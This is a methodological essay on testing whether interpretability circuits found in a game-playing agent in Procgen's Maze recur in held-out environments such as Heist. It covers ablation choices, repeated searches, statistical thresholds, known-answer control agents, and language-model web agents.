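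Sutter, Minder and colleagues removed this restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, some map will match any network to any algorithm. Intuitively, a powerful enough map can recover the original input from the activity, run the algorithm itself, and write back activity that produces the right output. On a name-completion task, they also found maps that scored 100% with randomly weighted language models that couldn't do the task. A researcher who fitted such a map separately in Maze and in Heist could appear to find the same route-finding algorithm in both games even if the agent had no route-finder.

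Linear maps are much less flexible than nonlinear ones, but they could miss a mechanism that the agent represents nonlinearly. A researcher can limit both problems by fitting the map in Maze and using it unchanged in Heist, so that it isn't fitted to the result being tested.

### Recurrent features with no measurable effect

Mao and colleagues found features that recurred without seeming to matter. The evidence is indirect because their agents are language models and the features recurred across prompts, not environments. They divided the use of memory into three stages. In the Write stage, the model extracts facts from a conversation. In the Manage stage, it decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact. In the Read stage, it uses stored facts to answer a question.

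For each stage, the researchers took 200 prompts that the model handled correctly and estimated which features most influenced its output. They counted how often each feature appeared among the most influential. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, some Write features appeared in all 200 cases. The researchers then set the ten most recurrent features to zero on prompts they had held out, and compared the effect with that of zeroing random active features from the same layers. The table shows the difference between the two effects on the probability of the model's normal output:

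| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion weights | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |

In the smallest model, the Write and Read features had no more effect than random ones, within the margin of error. The Read features responded only to formatting, which probably explains why they recurred, since every prompt for a stage used the same template. Ranking features by their estimated influence didn't prevent this. The Manage features also recurred but did affect the output, so the number of recurrences couldn't show which features mattered.

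The smallest model could still have a mechanism for writing or reading memories despite this result. It answered 34% of the test questions correctly, so some part of it must have produced those answers. The experiment zeroed only ten features and held the attention patterns fixed, so it could have missed a mechanism that was spread over many features or depended on attention. In the model with 8 billion weights, zeroing 100 Write features instead of ten raised the effect from 0.224 to 0.358.

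Mao and colleagues also tried a second memory system, with different prompts and a different format for stored facts, which is closer to a change of environment. In the 8-billion-weight model, one feature that was important in the Write and Read stages of the first system ranked among the top five in all three stages of the second. Zeroing the most recurrent features in the second system also had a larger effect than zeroing random ones, by 0.172 for Write, 0.760 for Manage and 0.301 for Read. These results are better evidence of reuse than the features that appeared in all 200 cases. However, the researchers zeroed the features as a group, so the effects can't be attributed to the shared feature alone.

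## What a held-out and cross-environment audit would have to show

A circuit that recurs in the data used to find it may not recur anywhere else. An auditor would therefore find a circuit in one game, such as Maze, write down what it should do in games that had no influence on the search, and then test those predictions. The agent's weights would stay fixed throughout.

### Success on familiar data

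Agents can look competent when researchers test them on familiar levels. In 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* described agents that trained on a fixed sequence of levels in each Procgen game. An agent started every episode on the first level and advanced until it failed. In most games the agents learned to complete the first several levels, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the researchers switched to random sequences, they saw that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Agents that trained on a random set of levels also overfitted when the set was small. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

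An agent like this could have a circuit that detects the fourth level and replays its solution. The circuit would have high recovery on the training levels, and ablating it would greatly reduce performance there, even though the circuit doesn't find routes.

An explanation can also fail on new data even when the network itself succeeds. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to close brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does with an attention head that compares two sets of vectors, called keys and queries. The researchers simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions that best summarised them on 1,000 training strings.

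The simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets, even with as few as four directions. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

Another simplification, which made the head attend only to the bracket it scored highest, caused the opposite error. The simplified version matched the original in every test except the one with deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

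Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained on Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For one head that seemed to copy earlier words, agreement on repeated words fell from 75% in Java to as low as 61% in the new languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so a circuit can pass one held-out test and fail another.

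These experiments simplified single attention heads, but ablating everything outside a circuit also simplifies the network and carries the same risk. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows one possible cause. A small network computed an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions along which its activity varied most, accuracy was perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. They had to keep at least four directions to raise accuracy on the hard feature above chance. An agent might similarly represent walls strongly and the colour of the next key weakly. A simplified account of the agent could then work perfectly in Maze, which has no keys, and fail in Heist.

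### Decisions to make before the test

The researcher should start by writing down the circuit's components and connections, what will replace everything outside it, and its predicted effects. The claim might be that 40 connections find a route to the agent's current target. In Heist, the current target is often a key, so ablating the connections should make the agent wander before it reaches the key, and patching them should redirect it. A researcher who writes the claim after seeing the results could call the circuit a success whether it tracks the key or the gem.

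Next, the researcher should divide the data by environment. Using some Heist frames for the search and others for the test would not show whether a circuit recurs in a new environment, because frames from one game share its rules and appearance, and frames from one episode largely repeat each other. If the claim is about games in general, closely related games belong on the same side of the split. Maze and Heist, for example, generate their walls with the same algorithm, so finding a Maze circuit again in Heist would be weak evidence about games without mazes. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which trains a program to locate circuits in networks it hasn't seen, keeps related cases together for this reason.

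The search should also avoid pooling games, because a pooled search can find a single circuit that scores well on every game even when the agent seems to use different mechanisms for them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows this problem with two language tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition had a recovery of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while a circuit found on boxes had a recovery of 0.60 on boxes and only 0.12 on addition. This suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. But a search on an equal mixture of the tasks found a single circuit with a recovery of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes.

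The single circuit was mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A search that pooled Maze and Heist could similarly return one circuit that works in both games, even if the agent uses a separate mechanism in each.

The researcher also has to choose the feature dictionary, the circuit size and the recovery that counts as a pass from the discovery games alone, before opening the held-out data. Averages used for ablation are a partial exception, because the average activity in Maze may be abnormal in Heist. The researcher can fix the rule in advance ("use the average for the current game") and calculate the Heist values from levels that don't count towards the score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses separate prompts for finding circuits, choosing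 between them (100 prompts), the final test (100) and the averages (100).

That study also shows why the choice of ablation matters. It made pairs of equally large circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones, and tested whether a standard score picked the circuit that performed better on new prompts. On a task where the model completed a range of dates with a later year, the score picked the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the ablated components took values from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were set to zero. When the score was wrong with components set to zero, the circuit it picked gave a later year 26 percentage points less often than the other circuit.

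The study attributes these errors partly to the abnormal input that the rest of the circuit receives. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors. However, the final test also ablated components, using values from other prompts, so the 53.4% may reflect disagreement between two ablation methods as much as a fault in using zeros. Either way, an audit that uses only one method could reach a conclusion that another method would reverse. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, reports results for several methods. It also tests whether a circuit works on a related task without a new search.

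### Repeating the search

A single search may return one of many circuits that work equally well, so the audit should repeat the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, develop this idea into a method with a guarantee. They run the search many times, each time deleting examples at random, and record how often each component appears. They include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the searches, and exclude it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise they make no claim about the component and leave it out of the final circuit.

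With a chosen level of statistical confidence, the decision about a component that passes either threshold will stay the same after up to r changes to the examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(d), rounded down,

and d is the probability of deleting each example. If each search deletes 90% of the examples and τ is 0.95, r is log(0.55)/log(0.9), or 5.7, which rounds down to 5. Adding, removing or replacing any five examples would not change the decision.

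In image classifiers, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unusual images than circuits from the ordinary search, and had up to 41% fewer neurons. One circuit for recognising crocodiles had included a component that responded to birds, which the method removed.

For an agent, the search should delete whole levels, because deleting single frames would leave many near-identical frames in the data. The guarantee also covers only small changes to the discovery data, so it would apply if five of the Maze levels had been different, but not if the agent moved to Heist. Stability in Maze is a reason to test the circuit in other environments, but it isn't evidence that the circuit recurs in them.

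### From new levels to a different game

The researcher can then test the unchanged circuit in conditions that differ more and more from the discovery data:

1. New levels of Maze, from the same program.
2. Maze with different colours or pictures but the same rules.
3. Maze with the same appearance but different rules or structure, such as corridors that form loops.
4. Heist, which has similar walls but requires keys.
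5. A game that doesn't share Maze's level generator.

Testing these in order makes a failure easier to interpret. A circuit that fails with new colours probably depends on the cheese's appearance, while one that fails only when corridors form loops may follow walls instead of finding routes. Testing only in Heist would not separate these explanations.

Recovery means little in a game the agent can't play. The researcher should therefore set a minimum gap between the scores of the whole agent and the fully ablated agent in advance, and report every game excluded for falling below it. Excluding games after seeing how well the circuit performed would reintroduce the selection problem the audit is meant to avoid.

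At each step, the researcher should also search for a native circuit, which is one found using data from the environment being tested but kept separate from the test data. If the Maze circuit fails in Heist but a Heist circuit of the same size works, the agent probably uses at least some different components in Heist. If both fail, the method may be unable to find circuits in Heist.

Rai and colleagues use this comparison for language models. They count a circuit as failing only when it falls short of the native circuit by more than chance would explain, a margin they estimate by repeatedly resampling the test examples. They compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences about two people and about three. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in seven neither did. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had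 a recovery of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

One-way transfer was the most common result, so an audit should test Heist circuits in Maze as well as Maze circuits in Heist. A Heist circuit might work in Maze because it contains everything Maze requires, plus separate components for handling keys. A researcher who tested only this direction might conclude that the games use the same circuit.

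The audit also has to report how small a difference it could have detected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that its transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, on a circuit's own condition. Without a figure like this, "no significant difference" could mean that the experimenter tested too few levels.

### A worked example

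Suppose a researcher imports a Maze circuit into Heist and measures the share of levels the agent completes. The numbers here are invented:

| Left intact in Heist | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agent | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Imported Maze circuit | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Random circuit of equal size | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Generic core of equal size | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The imported circuit's recovery is (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.80. The generic core recovers 0.70 by itself, so only the remaining 0.10 is evidence for anything specific to the Maze circuit. Comparing the imported circuit only with the random circuit, which recovers 0.10, would overstate the evidence for recurrence.

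The researcher has to identify the core without using Heist. One way is to find circuits for several unrelated behaviours in the discovery games and keep the components those circuits share. If the core were much smaller than the imported circuit, the comparison would be unfair.

Even 0.10 is only a rough estimate, because recoveries don't add up, and the Maze circuit probably contains much of the core. A more direct test is to start with the core, add the rest of the Maze circuit, and compare the gain with the gain from adding the same number of random components. A native circuit would also show how much there was to gain. If its recovery were 0.90, a circuit of this size could be expected to add at most about 0.20 to the core, and the Maze circuit would provide half of that.

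The difference between 0.74 and 0.66 could also be due to chance. If the researcher tests each circuit on 100 independent levels, the difference is 1.2 standard errors. With 500 levels each, it is 2.8. Testing both circuits on the same levels would usually make the comparison more precise.

The audit would also have to compare the circuit with many random circuits, rather than just one. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compares a circuit with a distribution of random ones. If the Maze circuit were no different from 99 random circuits, it would have a 1% chance of beating all of them.

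Their work also suggests that demanding a perfect circuit would be unrealistic. They used three strict tests of whether a circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it removes everything relevant to the task, and whether all its connections are needed. Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand passed all three. Of four circuits found in trained language models, one passed two tests, another passed one, and the other two passed none, although all four were far better than random. An audit should therefore set graded thresholds in advance rather than require perfection.

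### Damage and a transferred goal

The researcher checks whether the intact agent relies on the Maze circuit by ablating the part outside the core and leaving everything else running. Suppose this lowers the Heist score from 0.90 to 0.68, while ablating random components of the same number and type lowers it to 0.87. The score is then 0.19 lower than with the random ablation, which is good evidence that the agent uses the circuit in Heist.

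If the score had stayed at 0.89, the agent might have been using a different mechanism, or it might have a backup that takes over when the circuit fails. Ablating the imported and native circuits together could help reveal a backup.

The same ablation also has to leave an unrelated behaviour mostly intact. The experimenter could place the agent beside a lock with the right key and see whether it opens the lock, a task that requires no route-finding. If the score on this task falls only from 0.95 to 0.93, the circuit's specificity is 0.22/(0.22 + 0.02), or 0.92. If it falls as much as the Heist score, the "route-finder" is probably part of the core.

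The final test is to move information about the goal from one game to the other. In Heist, the researcher chooses a fork where the agent is about to turn right towards a key, then patches in the circuit's activity from a Maze level where the cheese is to the left. If the circuit represents the target's position in the same way in both games, the agent should turn left. The researcher has to predict the specific action, because a patch that merely disrupts the agent will also change what it does.

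Two controls make the result easier to interpret. A donor level with the cheese to the right measures how often disruption alone makes the agent turn left. A donor from Heist itself, with a key to the left, shows whether patching these components works at all. Suppose the agent turns left in 10% of cases with the first donor, 60% with the second and 45% with the Maze level that has the cheese on the left. The patch between games then has

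(45 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.70

of the effect of a patch within Heist. The researcher should try several pairs of levels with similar walls, since activity for a target in one part of the screen may have no effect in another. It also helps to repeat the test from Heist to Maze.

### Counting environments

A circuit that passes all these tests in Heist has passed in one held-out environment, whether the researcher used 50 levels or 50,000. More levels give a better estimate for Heist but no information about other games.

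Suppose a circuit would pass in a share p of all the games in some population. If a researcher draws n games at random, the probability that it passes in all of them is pⁿ. To find the values of p that a perfect result excludes at 95% confidence, set pⁿ to 0.05:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

Passing in all three games excludes only pass rates below 37%, so the circuit might still fail in most games.

| Result | Pass rates excluded at 95% confidence |
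|---|---|
| 3 of 3 games | Below 37% |
| 5 of 5 | Below 55% |
| 9 of 10 | Below 61% |
| 10 of 10 | Below 74% |
| 59 of 59 | Below 95% |

Procgen has only 16 games, so a circuit found in one of them could be tested in at most 15 others. These tests are fairly practical because every game uses the same 15 actions and screen size, which lets one network play them all. Using the results to estimate how often the circuit recurs in other games assumes that the Procgen games are a random sample of the games the claim covers. But the same team designed them all, with similar difficulty and little need for memory. Passing all 15 tests would show that the circuit recurs throughout Procgen, but it wouldn't give a reliable estimate for games by other designers.

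Researchers who study only Maze and Heist can show that one agent uses the same circuit in both games. This is an existence claim, so it needs no random sample. They would need many more games to claim that the agent generally reuses its circuits, and many more agents to extend that claim to agents in general.

### Agents with a known answer

An audit must also show that it can distinguish reuse from separate mechanisms. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. The same difficulty applies to game-playing agents, so researchers can compare an audit's result with the right answer only in agents whose circuits they have built in.

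*InterpBench* (2024), a collection of small transformers with known circuits, applies this standard to methods for checking circuits. A method is valid only if it distinguishes true circuits from false ones in practice. *InterpBench* starts with a simple program and uses the tool Tracr to translate it into a network's weights. Such networks look quite unlike ordinary trained ones, so a method that works on them might fail on trained ones. *InterpBench* therefore trains a new network to perform the same steps in the same places, but with more realistic weights.

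For Maze and Heist, an experimenter could build one set of agents with a single route-finder for both games, and a second set with two route-finders and a switch that selects one according to the game. Every agent should use the same early vision layers and the same action-choosing layers in both games. Otherwise the audit could pass just by detecting that the second set had nothing in common between games. Makou and colleagues used a similar control when they trained language models to follow two rules that relied on different components.

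The person who runs the audit shouldn't know which agent is which. The audit should find a shared route-finder in the first set of agents and separate ones in the second. If it gives the same result for both sets, that result is uninformative when it appears in an ordinary agent. A third set could have a shared route-finder and a private backup for each game, to test whether ablation misses shared circuits when the agent has an alternative.

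One agent of each kind isn't enough, for the same reason that three games aren't. Even if the audit classifies ten out of ten agents correctly, that rules out only accuracies below 74%. Training more agents shouldn't take too much compute. Training an agent on one Procgen game takes about three hours of GPU time on the easy setting, so training 20 agents on two games each might take about 120 hours, although building in a known circuit would add to this.

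An audit that passes the controls may still fail on ordinary agents, whose mechanisms may be messier than anything a researcher would build. Failing the controls is more informative, because a method that can't find a deliberately planted circuit is unlikely to find one that nobody designed.

### What each result permits

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims, and the evidence for them, into three levels. An association means that some activity and some behaviour occur together. An intervention shows what happens, on average, when an experimenter changes the activity. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case if the activity had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

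Their example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, is a good analogy for recurrence. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, an agent with one route-finder for both Maze and Heist may behave identically in every normal game to an agent with one for each. The two may react differently only when someone damages the Maze route-finder and then runs the agent in Heist.

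Applied to the audit, their approach suggests these conclusions:

| Result in the held-out game | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|
| The same components are active, but nobody has intervened | The activity recurs; the agent may not use it |
| The imported circuit recovers no more than the generic core | The core recurs; there is no evidence of a shared specialised circuit |
| It recovers more than the core, but ablating it does no special damage | It can help with the task, but the agent may rely on something else |
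| Ablating it harms unrelated behaviour just as much | The agent needs these components for general purposes |
| It passes the recovery, necessity and specificity tests, but the patch between games fails | The agent reuses the components; they may carry different information or carry it in a different form |
| It passes every test, including the patch | This agent uses the circuit for the same job in both games |
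| It fails, while an equally large native circuit passes | The agent uses at least partly different mechanisms |
| It works on new levels but fails when only the colours change | The circuit depends on the game's appearance |
| The native circuit also fails, or the agent can't play | No conclusion about recurrence |

These conclusions assume that the method has passed its controls and that a patch within the held-out game works. Even the strongest conclusion is only about "a circuit", not "the circuit", because other sets of components may be equally sufficient, as Joshi and colleagues note.

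They also treat necessity more strictly than most circuit studies do. They describe an ablation experiment as showing an average effect over the tested cases. The claim that a circuit was necessary at one particular fork is counterfactual, so it requires specifying what else stays the same. Procgen makes this easier because its games are deterministic. An experimenter can save the game at the fork, fix the agent's random choices, and continue from that point with and without the ablation. This shows what would have happened under that ablation, although a different replacement for the missing activity might give a different result.

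Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method justified. The rate was highest in papers about finding circuits, at 64% on average. These figures are uncertain because language models did the labelling and agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was. When the main labelling model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, its overall rate fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues also stress that the gap concerns wording and doesn't mean the findings are wrong. The audit, however, has to test whether a result such as "ablating these channels lowers the score in both games" justifies the stronger claim that "the agent navigates with one circuit".

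### Agents built on language models

Several parts of the audit are harder when the agent is a language model that reads a description of its situation and writes its next action. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box that didn't exist.

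The researchers had trouble finding a small circuit for this error. They tried many combinations of strengthening attention heads and weakening MLP blocks, and the best one fixed 8.9% of the invalid actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. A single direction in the model's activations worked much better. A probe could predict invalid actions before the model began to write, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. Pushing the activations along a similar direction, found slightly later in the model's response, corrected up to 85% of the invalid actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for the whole dataset, invalid actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%, and about half of the remaining errors would be new ones introduced by the intervention.

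So the researchers could control the behaviour without knowing which components produced it. An audit could still test whether the direction works on other websites, but success would be evidence that the same direction controls the behaviour there, not that the same circuit produces it. In a test much like changing the colours in Maze, the researchers replaced the list's JSON format with a numbered list. The available actions stayed the same, but the probe became much less accurate and the intervention lost much of its effect, so the direction must have depended partly on the format.

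Matched inputs are also harder to create on live websites than in Maze. An experimenter can move the cheese in Maze without changing the walls, but valid and invalid actions on live websites tend to come from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to create pairs by deleting the valid action that the model had chosen, but this produced an invalid action only 38% of the time. After one step, the two runs had usually become too different to compare.

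The model could also get the same information from several places. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the chosen element earlier in the episode, so it could recover the element from its history even when the action list was corrupted. A necessity test that damaged only the components reading the list might therefore find no effect, even if the model normally relied on them.

Separate environments are also harder to define on the web than in games. Two websites may use the same template, which makes them more like two levels of a game than two games, while one website may require quite different skills on different pages. The study does not show whether a planning circuit found in a web agent would have an equivalent in an agent that writes code or controls a robot. Saved copies of websites would make that question easier to study, because an experimenter could restore the same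 page and history and change one thing at a time.
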